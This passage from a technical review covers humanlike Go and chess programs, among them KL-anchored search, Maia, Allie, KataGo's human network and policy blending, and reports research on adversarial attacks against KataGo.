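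In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured the change using nearly 70,000 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one corner of the board. The first superhuman Go program became available to the public in February 2017. The pattern that later became the most popular had almost never appeared before then, but its share soon reached 18.7%, and the old favourites quickly fell out of use.

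Openings also became less varied. The four most common patterns made up 8–13% of the total for about 15 years, then rose to 37%. A standard index of concentration rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. Its inverse, the number of equally popular patterns that would produce the same concentration, fell from about 200 to about 20.

The strongest players changed most. By 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because engines recommend moves without explaining them, so only a very strong player can understand a recommendation and follow it up. The study has no comparison group without access to engines, but such an abrupt change after years of stability is hard to explain without them.

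A player can copy an opening without making better decisions later in the game. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used an engine to grade 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021. Move quality rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and those new moves were better than before. Because an engine did the grading, players who copy engines will score well almost automatically, but this is a modest objection when the programs are so much stronger than people.

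Novelty and uniformity can rise together if everyone adopts the same new moves. The American Go teacher Nate Morse offers another explanation in an interview with Lantz in *go lives*. He thinks people learned new sequences from engines, but the main lesson was that they could break off any sequence early and play elsewhere.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with the help of knowledge learned from an engine and a two-stone handicap, a head start worth about 18 points. In the second game he played a long and notoriously difficult corner sequence without error. According to Morse, Shin had memorized the answers from KataGo. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that he had five hours to think while KataGo had 20 seconds a move, and that most observers had thought even one win would be a success.

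Human play is therefore a reference that changes over time. *KataGo v1.15.x* announces a network that predicts human moves and lets the user choose a rank, or a year of professional play as far back as 1800. Its predictions for the 3-3 invasion change sharply as the chosen year moves through 2017 and 2018. Jacob and colleagues used a human Go policy trained on games from 1900 to 2014, so it describes how professionals played before that change. If it were used as an anchor today, it would penalize a program for early invasions that professionals now play.

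### A weakness that amateurs don't share

Morse thinks that Shin calculated better than KataGo throughout the match, and that KataGo's real advantage is in evaluating who is ahead. Its evaluations are superhuman on average but fail completely in some positions.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its main method, the cyclic attack, starts with a small group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside, and KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it.

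The adversary isn't a strong player. Wang, Pelrine and colleagues report in *Human games* that Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, won both his games against it comfortably. It planned as if he were a version of KataGo, which may have put it at a disadvantage, but the researchers doubt that a better model of him would have changed the result. An earlier adversary with a different trick lost to him by more than 250 points.

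People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without further computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against a bot that was then the strongest on a major Go server. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the bot was far enough ahead to win anyway. He also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap, which would make a top human player practically certain to win. The weakness is not specific to KataGo, since he won six of nine games against Leela Zero, a separate self-play program.

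The most likely cause is that self-play selects its own training positions. A program learns mostly from situations that arise between two copies of itself, and neither copy tries to build such a ring. Developers add random moves to widen the range of positions, but that doesn't always help. Wu noticed that the network often misjudged good random moves at first, and the search abandoned them before finding that they were good. He made KataGo explore such moves for longer. This helps with good moves that the search neglects, but it can't teach the network about positions that its games never reach.

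The lack of human games may not explain this fault. None of these experiments tested a comparable program trained on human games, and rings like this are presumably rare in those games too. A novice can see the danger, even in an unfamiliar shape, by applying the general rule that a group with no way out will be captured. KataGo appears to have learned something that works like this rule in ordinary positions but not in these. Its rating hardly reflects the fault because normal opponents almost never create such positions.

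In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. One added hand-built examples of the attack to KataGo's training. Another repeatedly trained new adversaries, then trained the program against them. The third used a different type of network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

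## Search held close to a human policy

Pure self-play gives developers little control over how humanlike a model will be. They have more if they start from a human policy, strengthen it with search, and penalize the search for departing from the moves people make. In chess and Go, a light search of this kind makes an imitator much stronger and, up to a point, better at predicting human moves.

### Weighing value against human habit

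Suppose that a program has a human policy τ for some position and an estimate Q(a) of the value of each legal move a. If it always played the most valuable move, it would ignore how people play. If it copied τ, it would ignore value. As a compromise, it can use the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

The sum is the expected value of π. The rest is a reverse KL penalty, weighted by λ, that anchors π to the human policy.

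To find the best policy, consider what happens when π gives move a slightly more probability. The total changes at the rate

Q(a) − λ · ln[π(a)/τ(a)] − λ

If this rate were higher for one move than for another, shifting some probability to the first move would improve the total. At the best policy, the rate must therefore be the same for every move. This means that ln[π(a)/τ(a)] equals Q(a)/λ plus a constant, so

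π(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Z is the sum of τ(b) · exp(Q(b)/λ) over all legal moves b, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each move's human probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the move's value.

In an imaginary position with three reasonable moves, people play A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The moves' values are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.60 respectively, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so the move people play most often is the weakest.

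| Policy | A | B | C | Expected value | KL(π‖τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.465 | 0 |
| λ = 1 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.472 | 0.003 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.530 | 0.32 |
| λ = 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.590 | 1.59 |
| Value only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.600 | 2.30 |

With λ at 0.1, the program plays B most often, though B is neither the most popular move nor the most valuable. This policy achieves almost half of the possible gain in value with about a seventh of the divergence needed for the full gain. The first gains require little divergence because the program can make them by shifting probability among moves that people already play, while the last gains require it to abandon those moves almost completely.

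Staying at τ incurs no penalty, so the best policy departs from τ only if it gains at least the anchor weight λ in value for each unit of divergence. The gain can't exceed the range of possible values, so the divergence can't exceed that range divided by λ. Jacob and colleagues proved a similar limit for the search they built for Diplomacy.

A fourth move, D, has a value of 0.90, but people play it only once in a million times. With λ at 0.1, the program plays D about once in 18,000 times. It plays D 12% of the time at 0.03, 54% at 0.025 and 96% at 0.02. A small change in the anchor weight can therefore take the program from almost never playing a move to nearly always playing it.

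Comparing D with C shows why the change is so sudden. People play C 100,000 times as often as D. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5, so D overtakes C when its lead in value exceeds 11.5 · λ. With λ at 0.1, D would need a lead of 1.15, which is impossible because values run from 0 to 1. With λ at 0.02, D needs a lead of 0.23, and its lead is 0.30.

An anchor of this kind allows strange moves, but sets how much better they must appear to be. If D's true value is 0.30 but it has been mistakenly estimated at 0.90, a low anchor weight lets the program choose D as easily as if 0.90 were correct. KataGo's vulnerability to the cyclic attack shows that even very strong programs make such mistakes. The anchor offers some protection against overvalued moves that people rarely play, but much less against those they often play.

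### Tree search applies a similar penalty

Monte Carlo tree search already contains something like this penalty, although its designers didn't derive it from one. At each position it passes through, the search follows the move with the highest score, which is

Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here n(a) is the number of times the search has tried move a from this position, and N is the total for all moves. The part of the score after Q(a) is a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has seldom tried. The constant c, which papers usually write as c_puct, sets the size of the bonus.

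In the earlier position with moves A, B and C, suppose c is 1 and the search has tried A 30 times, B 12 times and C 7 times. Then N is 49 and √N is 7.

- A scores 0.40 + 0.6 · 7/31, or about 0.54.
- B scores 0.55 + 0.3 · 7/13, or about 0.71.
- C scores 0.60 + 0.1 · 7/8, or about 0.69.

The search tries B next. This shrinks B's bonus and slightly enlarges the other two, so after two more visits to B, the search tries C. Within each simulation, the search chooses a move this way at every position until it reaches a new one. It then averages the new position's estimated value into Q for every move that led there. After the last simulation, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in the new policy.

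Each visit lowers the score of the leading move, so the scores gradually draw level. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the ideal result as the policy that makes all of them equal. With enough simulations, a move's score is approximately Q(a) + λ · τ(a)/π(a), where π(a) is its share of the visits and λ is about c/√N. Setting every score to the same number α gives

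π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (α − Q(a))

In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020), Grill, Altché and colleagues proved that this policy maximizes

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(τ‖π)

They also proved that the selection rule always picks the move for which slightly more visits would raise this total fastest, so the visit shares follow the best policy as the search proceeds.

This is a forward KL penalty, because the human policy comes first in the KL divergence. The direction makes only a moderate difference for the three moves above. With λ at 0.1, the forward version plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.26, 0.38 and 0.35. With λ at 0.02, it still plays people's favourite move 6% of the time, while the reverse version almost never plays it.

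With λ at 0.1, the reverse version almost never plays move D, but the forward version plays it 76% of the time, because a forward penalty hardly discourages new moves.

In practice, the search would almost certainly never try D, so it would never learn D's value. An untried move has no value estimate of its own, so the program needs a default. Jacob and colleagues use the average value of the moves already tried, which here is about 0.52. C's score never falls below 0.60, and D's bonus is tiny because people almost never play D. With c at 1, the search would need about seven billion simulations before it tried D once. If people played D once in 10,000 times, the rate Google DeepMind estimated for AlphaGo's move 37, the search would need about 700,000 simulations.

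The human policy therefore both penalizes departures from human play and largely determines which moves the search examines. Grill and colleagues regard the second effect as a weakness, because the search may need a large budget before it first tries a good move. For a program meant to play like a person, the same effect is also a safeguard against moves that people are unlikely to play.

A longer search improves the value estimates, but it also lets play move further from the human policy, because the anchor weight λ is about c/√N. Four times as many simulations halve λ. With c at 2, λ is about 0.29 after 49 simulations and 0.03 after 4,900. A value of c that gives human-like play in a short search may therefore give engine-like play in a long one.

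Visit shares match the ideal policy only approximately. Grill and colleagues show that, if the values stay fixed, the error for any one move is at most (M − 1)/(M + N), where M is the number of legal moves and N is the number of simulations. With 30 legal moves, the error could be as large as 0.37 after 49 simulations, but at most 0.03 after 1,000. Most human-like programs use short searches, so the theory is only an approximate guide to what c does in them.

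AlphaZero uses the same selection rule, but with its own network's policy in place of τ. Because self-play keeps updating that policy, the penalty discourages only sudden departures from the latest version, and over many rounds the policy can move any distance from where it began. To keep a program near human play, the penalty has to be measured against a fixed human policy.

### A small search on top of Maia

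Jacob and colleagues tested how much search loses when it is held close to a fixed human policy. For chess they used the original Maia networks, and for Go they trained their own network on professional games. Each search ran 50 simulations per move. The same networks supplied the values, because they had also learned to predict the winners of human games, so no knowledge came from an engine.

They varied c and measured both the accuracy in predicting recorded human moves and the score in 1,000 games against the same network without search, counting a draw as half a win. The table gives the results for Maia 1900, predicting players in its own rating band, and for the Go network, predicting professionals. Grill and colleagues' formula gives the anchor weight, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1.

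| c_puct | Approximate λ | Chess accuracy | Chess win rate | Go accuracy | Go win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 1.43 | 53.6% | 72% | 58.1% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 54.0% | 80% | 58.3% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 54.3% | 88% | 58.5% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 53.8% | 92% | 58.1% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 52.4% | 94% | 57.1% | 96% |

As c falls from 10 to 2, the program gets stronger and better at predicting people. Below 2 it keeps getting stronger but predicts people less well, and at 0.5 it predicts them worse than the network does without search. The pattern is almost identical in chess and Go, although the chess players were amateurs playing fast games and the Go players were professionals.

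NLL follows the same pattern. For Maia 1900 it fell from 1.440 without search to 1.418 at c = 2, then rose to 1.529 at c = 0.5. The improvement at c = 2 shows that moderate search gives better probabilities for the whole range of human moves, as well as a better first choice. Jacob and colleagues couldn't calculate NLL from visit shares, because one human move with no visits would make the average infinite, so they used the ideal policy from Grill and colleagues' theory.

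A score of 88% corresponds to a lead of about 350 Elo, which could close much of the gap between Maia 1900 and the players it imitates. But Jacob and colleagues didn't test the program against people, and a program's score against a weaker version of itself may overstate its gain against other opponents.

Some of the gain could also come from less random play, since search concentrates probability on fewer moves. The researchers checked this by repeating the matches with both sides at a temperature of 0.3. At c = 10, the score in chess fell from 72% to 62%, so reduced randomness probably explains much of the benefit of a very light search. At c = 2, it fell only from 88% to 86%, so most of that gain must come from choosing better moves.

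The anchored-policy formula suggests why a moderate search can improve both measures. Suppose one move is worse than another by 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1, a serious mistake. With λ at 0.29, the formula cuts the odds of playing the worse move to about a sixth of what they were. If the difference is only 0.05, the odds fall by less than a fifth. A search with this anchor weight mostly removes serious mistakes and leaves people's preferences among sound moves nearly intact. Strong players avoid most of those mistakes too, so the predictions improve.

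With λ at 0.07, a difference of 0.05 doubles the odds, so the search now also favours one move over another when people consider them about equally good. The reason may be a small advantage that people can't see or a small error in the value estimate. Either way, the program departs from human habits and gains less in return. From c = 2 to c = 0.5, chess accuracy falls by 1.9 points while the score rises from 88% to 94%.

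How much search is too much depends on the players' ratings. For players rated 1100, the best setting was c = 5, and reducing c to 0.5 made accuracy 3.7 points lower than with no search. The drop was 2.3 points for players rated 1500 and 0.8 for those rated 1900. Weaker players overlook much of what even a short search finds, so a program that finds it no longer plays like them.

Search also improves predictions more when players have more time to think. In three-minute games, the best search setting raised accuracy at predicting the moves of 1900-rated players by 0.8 points. In games of 15 minutes with 15 extra seconds per move, it raised accuracy by 2.2 points, although the sample was small. This suggests that a short search partly reproduces the calculation that people do, and that they do more of it when they have more time. If search only repaired faults in the network, there would be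 little reason to expect the gain to grow with thinking time.

### Why search had seemed to hurt

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had earlier reported the opposite. When they added ten simulations to Maia, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points, and further simulations made no difference. They concluded that the network should predict human moves without any search, and the published Maia models work that way.

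Jacob and colleagues discuss a similar finding in a companion paper by the Maia team, where the search used a standard engine's parameters. Developers choose those parameters to win games, and Jacob and colleagues got the opposite result with a different range of parameters. The choice of parameters probably explains the original study's result too.

The constant c is unlikely to be the only parameter responsible. For a given c, the search is anchored more strongly with ten simulations than with 50, so the shorter search should have stayed closer to Maia's predictions. The loss of accuracy was also larger than any that Jacob and colleagues measured, even at their lowest setting. And if c alone were responsible, accuracy should have kept changing as the number of simulations grew.

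The default value for untried moves is another possible cause. Jacob and colleagues note that it differs between major programs and is often undocumented. Some programs treat an untried move as a loss, while others use the current value of the position, sometimes with a deduction. In a search of ten simulations, most legal moves remain untried, so the default can determine where nearly all the visits go. If it is too high, the search spreads its few visits over moves that people hardly ever play.

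Search can still greatly reduce move-prediction accuracy in newer work. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) adapted Maia-2 to imitate 16 individual champions, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. The adapted network matched 45.5% of the champions' moves. Adding search with 100 simulations and c set to 1.5 lowered accuracy to 26.3%.

Those settings give an anchor weight of about 0.15. At almost the same weight, Jacob and colleagues' search was 0.6 points more accurate than Maia. Sogliuzzo and colleagues' search also discarded any move the network gave a probability below 1%, which should have kept it closer to human play. They think the search explored too broadly, but a fall of 19 points suggests a problem elsewhere, perhaps in Maia-2's value estimates or in the treatment of untried moves.

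The same study found that search brought the program closer to the champions on a measure of style. The researchers compared the mix of board changes in each champion's games with the program's, on a scale where 0 means identical. Search reduced the average difference from 0.141 to 0.101, while two sets of the same champion's games differed by 0.046. But a program could match the mix by making the right kinds of moves in the wrong positions, and Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search may simply have smoothed out the mix. The fall in accuracy is more reliable evidence, because accuracy compares the program with the champion one position at a time.

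### Longer search where people think longer

People spend more time on a difficult sacrifice than on an obvious recapture, but a fixed budget gives both the same amount of search. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues instead based the length of Allie's search on how long a person would think. Allie's network predicts this time in seconds, along with the next move, and its predictions follow real thinking times reasonably well. The program multiplies the predicted time by a constant to get the number of simulations, and the researchers set the constant so that the average was 50.

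If c stayed the same, a longer search would also let Allie move further from the human policy. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues therefore increase c in proportion to the square root of the search budget, which keeps λ constant. When Allie searches longer in a difficult position, its value estimates improve, but it stays just as close to the human policy.

They tested the method on Lichess over several weeks, in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. Five programs took part. One was the original Maia, with the network closest to the opponent's rating. The other four were versions of Allie:

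- **Sampled:** chose moves at random according to the human policy, with no search.
- **Most likely move:** always played the policy's first choice, with its rating set to 2500.
- **Fixed search:** ran 50 simulations for every move.
- **Adaptive search:** ran 50 simulations on average, with more where people would think longer.

Every program except the version fixed at 2500 was meant to match its opponent's level. The researchers sorted opponents into rating bands 200 points wide and calculated each program's performance rating against each band. The skill gap is the difference between that rating and the opponents' average rating, so a program that scores 50% against every band has a gap of zero.

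| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against 1100s | Performance against 2500s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampled | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, most likely move | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

The version of Allie that always played its most likely move has a large average gap mainly because its target was 2500 against every opponent, so the useful comparison is among the other three versions. Against the strongest opponents, a fixed search raised performance by 182 points, and allocating the same amount of search by human thinking time added another 210 points.

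Chance accounts for part of these figures. If the games were spread evenly over five programs and eight rating bands, each result would be based on fewer than 200 games, and even a perfectly matched program would show an average gap of about 20 Elo. The strongest band probably had fewer games than the rest, but a gap of 210 points is still hard to attribute to chance.

Adaptive search matched beginners less well. Against players rated around 1100, it performed at a rating of 1196, further from their level than the version without search. This fits Jacob and colleagues' finding that search makes a program less like weak players. Using the same anchor weight at every level probably gives beginners an opponent that calculates more than they do.

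In the trial, Allie was an even match for very strong online players at blitz. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues describe its performance against the top group as that of a fellow grandmaster, but the ratings come from Lichess, where 2500 is roughly the top 0.4% of players, and not from the official tournaments where players earn that title.

Move-matching accuracy barely differed between the methods. It was 55.7% without search and 55.9% with adaptive search. Fixed search was practically as accurate as adaptive search, even though the two were 210 points apart against strong opponents.

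A better imitator predicts ordinary human moves more accurately, while search mostly prevents rare but serious mistakes. On the same test positions, Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3 reached 57.1% accuracy without search, a gain seven times as large as Allie got from searching. Developers can combine a better imitator with search, as Carlson does by guiding a search with Maia-3 in chess and with KataGo's human network in Go.

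Opponents still noticed faults in Allie when it used search. A player rated 2004 said the least human part of its play was its willingness to trade pieces when it was a full piece behind. People who are behind usually avoid trades, because a complicated position gives the opponent more chances to go wrong. Other players complained that Allie blundered late in the game. All of them knew they were playing a program, which may have made them look for such faults.

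Allie's value estimates come entirely from the results of human games. They correlate with those results about as well as Stockfish's evaluations do, and sometimes better, perhaps because Allie also receives the players' ratings. Such an estimate measures a player's chances against people of a certain strength rather than the result of perfect play. It suits a program meant to be a fair opponent, but helps little in positions that people misjudge. KataGo instead uses values from its own superhuman search in the anchored-policy formula.

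## Joining a human policy to a separate engine

Allie and the programs of Jacob and colleagues learn their moves and value estimates from human games. Other designs use a human policy to propose moves and a superhuman engine to evaluate them. KataGo applies a fixed formula to the engine's values. The Blend model multiplies the human policy by the engine's policy. Matilda learns from human games how closely to follow the engine.

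### KataGo's weighting rule

KataGo's human network appeared in July 2024 as an addition to the engine's ordinary self-play network. It covers amateur ranks from 20 kyu, for beginners, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 9 dan, for the strongest players. The release notes, KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, compare its predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" (reading is the Go term for calculation). They say it is therefore likely to be less accurate at high dan ranks.

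The human network also predicts who will win, but KataGo's documentation warns about these predictions. In recorded handicap games, for example, White is usually the stronger player, which can bias the estimate. For stronger play in a human style, the documentation therefore combines the human network's moves with the main engine's judgment. The engine searches all the moves that people are likely to play, then picks one at random with probability proportional to

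human probability × exp(utility / 0.5)

This is the anchored-policy formula with an anchor weight of 0.5. Utility combines the chance of winning with the expected margin. If only winning counts, utility runs from −1 to 1, so an anchor weight of 0.5 corresponds to 25 percentage points in the chance of winning.

At this setting the rule penalizes mistakes only mildly. A move that lowers winning chances by 5 points keeps 82% of its original odds relative to the best move, and one that lowers them by 25 points keeps 37%. Suppose 60% of players choose a move that lowers their winning chances by 25 points and the other 40% find the best move. The program will still make the mistake 36% of the time.

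Under this rule, the program also rarely plays moves that people overlook, because the rule can multiply the odds of one move against another by at most about 55. If a move that people play once in 10,000 times won the game and every other move lost it, the program would still play it only about 0.5% of the time. To play at a superhuman level, it would need a divisor well below 0.5 or some other source of strength. The documentation suggests adjusting the divisor and lowering the temperature.

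A later release, KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis + more bugfixes*, includes example settings for "very strong (possibly mildly-superhuman) play" that keep some human style. It gives no match results or prediction accuracy to support this description. The forum announcement, *KataGo v1.15.x*, said testing was at a very early stage. When a reader asked how strong the network was at each rank, nobody gave figures.

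Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, measured the human network without the engine's values. Its accuracy at predicting the players' moves rose from 40.0% in games between 16-kyu players to 56.3% in games between 9-dan players. They also set it to 8 kyu, 3 kyu and 2 dan and had it play 200 games at each level against a program of about that rank. It won 28%, 38.5% and 24.5% of the games when it sampled moves from the policy, and 82.5%, 97.5% and 96% when it always played its most likely move.

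Slightly lower temperatures, between 0.83 and 0.95, brought the results close to 50% in a version that also favoured moves near the opponent's last one. The opponents were programs, not people, so this is only a rough check of rank, but it shows that temperature alone can greatly change the network's strength. A test of KataGo's near-superhuman settings would therefore need to measure separately how much strength comes from the engine's evaluations and how much from less random play. Neither KataGo's developers nor Hsueh and Ikeda report such a test.

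KataGo can also use the human network inside its search. With one set of parameters in the documentation, about 90% of the search follows moves that people would probably play, while KataGo's main network evaluates the positions at the end of each line. The resulting estimate is closer to the chance of winning if people finish the game. A user can apply this to the opponent's moves alone, which encourages trick plays that work only if the opponent makes a mistake. The developers warn that this could work "too" well and backfire. Few people had experimented with these modes when the developers described them.

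### Blending two policies

Ogawa, Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *More Human-Like Gameplay by Blending Policies From Supervised and Reinforcement Learning*, use the engine's policy in place of its values. Thanks to self-play, that policy already contains much of what a search would find. If H is the human policy and E the engine's, the blended policy is

π(a) = H(a)^α · E(a)^(1−α) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. At α = 1 the program is a pure imitator, and at α = 0 it is the engine's network. The move it ranks first is the one the anchored-policy formula would rank first if the value of each move were ln E(a) and the anchor weight were α/(1−α).

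Multiplying the policies lets either network nearly rule out a move by giving it a very low probability. The example below compares the blend with a simple weighted average in an imaginary position, with α at 0.6.

| Move | Human policy | Engine policy | Weighted average | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting blunder | 50% | 0.1% | 30% | 7% |
| Sound and familiar | 40% | 30% | 36% | 58% |
| Sound but unfamiliar | 10% | 69.9% | 34% | 35% |

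The averaged policy still plays the blunder 30% of the time because the human policy gives it such a high probability. In preliminary tests, averaging also matched fewer human moves than multiplying did.

Ogawa and colleagues designed the method for games that have fewer records than chess. They trained small imitators on 720,000 games each of chess and Go and 760,000 of shogi, then combined them with the policies of Leela, KataGo and DLshogi, without search. For each group of players, they chose the α that worked best on a separate set of games. The gain below is in percentage points of move-matching accuracy over the imitator alone.

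| Game | Players | Best α | Gain | Blend's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rated 1100–1199 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 47.1% |
| Chess | Rated 1900–1999 | 0.56 | 3.4 | 50.7% |
| Go | 3 kyu | 0.85 | 0.9 | 51.0% |
| Go | 6 dan | 0.54 | 6.0 | 53.4% |
| Shogi | Lowest-rated sixth | 0.89 | 0.3 | 56.9% |
| Shogi | Highest-rated sixth | 0.63 | 2.0 | 58.5% |

In all three games, the engine should get more weight when the players are stronger, and it adds little for weaker ones. The exact weight matters little, since moving α by 0.1 from its best value lowers the score by only 0.1–0.2 points.

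Blending helps an imitator more when it has learned less. In *Data-Efficient Human-Like Policies at the Group and Individual Levels*, Ogawa (2026) repeated the shogi experiment with an imitator trained on only 10,000 games. For the top group, blending added 16 points, compared with 5 for an imitator trained on about 120,000 games and 2 for one trained on the full set. Even when trained on the full set, the imitator matched fewer of the top group's moves than DLshogi's policy did.

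Blending the original Maia networks, trained on 12 million games each, with a superhuman engine's policy gained 0.2 points for players rated in the 1100s and 1.1 points for those in the 1900s. Jacob and colleagues got the same two gains on different test games by adding a short search that used Maia's own values. The engine's policy therefore seems to have been no more useful for predicting club-level chess players than a short search with values learned from human games.

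The results were different in Go, where Ogawa and colleagues added the search method of Jacob and colleagues to their own imitator. Adding search gained nothing at 3 kyu and 0.8 points at 6 dan, while blending gained 0.9 and 6.0 points. Ogawa and colleagues suggest that search hardly ever chose difficult moves that were rare in the imitator's training games, whereas KataGo's policy could propose them directly. The comparison also put search at a disadvantage, because it relied on a small network trained on amateur games to evaluate positions.

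Poor training can't be the whole explanation in Go, because KataGo's much better human network gained from blending too. Hsueh and Ikeda combined it with KataGo's self-play policy and tested the combination on professional games. Accuracy rose from 55.5% to 56.8% on games from 2012 and from 56.6% to 58.6% on games from 2022. The larger gain in 2022 fits the evidence that professionals now play more like engines, but the engine also improved predictions for the 2012 games, which were played before any Go program could beat professionals.

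### Which mistakes blending removes

To find out where the gain comes from, Ogawa and colleagues examined 8,926 undecided positions from the games of the top shogi group. Blending corrected a wrong prediction in 6.1% of them and made a correct one wrong in 3.9%, a net gain of 2.2 points. In about a sixth of the positions, an independent engine rated the imitator's first choice as a serious mistake, and these positions accounted for 1.5 of the 2.2 points. So blending helps mainly where the imitator's first choice is a bad move that a person would have avoided.

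But people make serious mistakes, and blending removes some of those too. In 1,000 positions from middle-rated games, Ogawa compared how much each policy's move and the person's move reduced the chance of winning. The imitator's move was worse than the person's by more than 5 percentage points in 6.2% of positions. Blending reduced this to 4.1%, close to DLshogi's 3.7%. The blend's move was better than the person's by the same margin in 12.5% of positions, compared with 10.2% for the imitator and 14.7% for DLshogi.

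Blending therefore removed most of the extra blunders that DLshogi would have avoided, but moved only about halfway towards DLshogi in avoiding the mistakes people did make. Each change involves about 20 positions, so these proportions are approximate. Ogawa considers it more unnatural for a program to make a blunder that no person would make than to avoid one that a person did make, and by that standard the trade-off is good. However, the blended program probably plays better than the people it is predicting.

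### Matilda learns when to trust the engine

KataGo's rule and the Blend model give the engine the same weight in every position at a given setting, whereas Carlson's Matilda learns a separate correction for each move. A version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters first gives every legal move a probability. Carlson doesn't train this network any further. Its 16 most likely moves become the candidates, and these include the move the player chose in 99.7% of positions even above a rating of 3000.

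Stockfish then searches only those candidates, to a depth of 14 half-moves with a limit of ten seconds. It reports each move's evaluation, its rank and how far it falls short of the best. A small network with 1.7 million parameters compares the candidates, taking into account the position and the time control, and gives each a correction δ. The new probability is

p(a) = H(a) · exp(δ(a)) / Z

KataGo's rule uses utility divided by 0.5 where Matilda uses δ. Matilda's training adjusts δ to predict human moves as well as possible. If strong players often fall for a particular kind of trap, the network can learn to leave the losing move's probability unchanged. Before training, every δ is zero, so Matilda's predictions are identical to Maia-3's.

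In blitz games by players rated above 3000, Matilda raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% and cut NLL by 18.5%. The table shows the reduction in NLL by rating and the results of a smaller experiment in which Carlson trained matching versions with and without engine scores on blitz and rapid games together.

| Rating | Full Matilda, blitz | Effect of Stockfish's scores | Effect of Leela's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
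| 2700–2800 | 0.4% | – | – |
| 2800–2900 | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.6% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Above 3000 | 18.5% | 9.6% | 6.6% |

Carlson gave Matilda engine scores for blitz only from 2800 upwards, so the jump at 2800 may not be the point where calculation starts to matter. In rapid games, where Matilda had scores from 2500 upwards, it already gained 6.8% between 2700 and 2800, though Maia-3 had more room for improvement there because it learned only from blitz. We therefore can't tell from this experiment at what rating engine scores begin to help.

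Maia-3 is also a weak baseline for elite players. Its training grouped all players rated above 2600 together, and that group contributed no more data than any 100-point band below it. In one test position, raising the requested rating from 2600 to 3200 cut the probability of the model's top move from 65% to 27%, a change that Carlson considers too large for the training data to justify.

The paired experiment is better evidence that the engine helps, because both versions had the same data, starting settings and training schedule. The version without engine scores improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%, so extra elite games and a new network helped little by themselves. With Stockfish's scores, the gain over Maia-3 above 3000 was 10.1%. The full Matilda, trained on much more data, gained 21.9% on the same mixture of blitz and rapid. Carlson did not train a full-sized version without engine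 scores, so it's unclear how much of the additional gain comes from the engine.

Replacing Stockfish with Leela made little difference for players rated below 3000, although the engines search and evaluate differently. Above 3000, Leela's scores helped less, which Carlson attributes to Leela's small search of 800 nodes. He trained a new version on Leela's scores for this test, so the result doesn't show that users can change engines without retraining. In another test, he gave a trained network scores from a much deeper Stockfish search. The two depths agreed on the best candidate in only 68% of positions, yet the gain was unchanged for players between 2800 and 3000 and 1.9 points larger above that.

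### Recognition and calculation in expert play

Psychologists have long debated how much chess skill depends on recognizing good moves and how much on calculating their consequences. Carlson cites Adriaan de Groot, who found that masters calculate little more than weaker players, and William Chase and Herbert Simon, who attributed the masters' advantage to perception. Matilda seems to offer a way to separate recognition from calculation, with Maia-3 representing the first and the engine the second. Carlson concludes that the engine checks a few candidate moves deeply, which a network trained on recognition does not do.

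To support this, he divides the positions above 2800 by whether Maia-3's favourite move was at least a pawn worse than the best candidate and whether the player chose Stockfish's top move.

| Maia-3's favourite | Player's move | Positions | Effect of engine scores on NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pawn or more worse | Stockfish's choice | 886 | 41.3% lower |
| A pawn or more worse | Another move | 1,673 | 3.8% higher |
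| Sound | Stockfish's choice | 23,317 | 21.4% lower |
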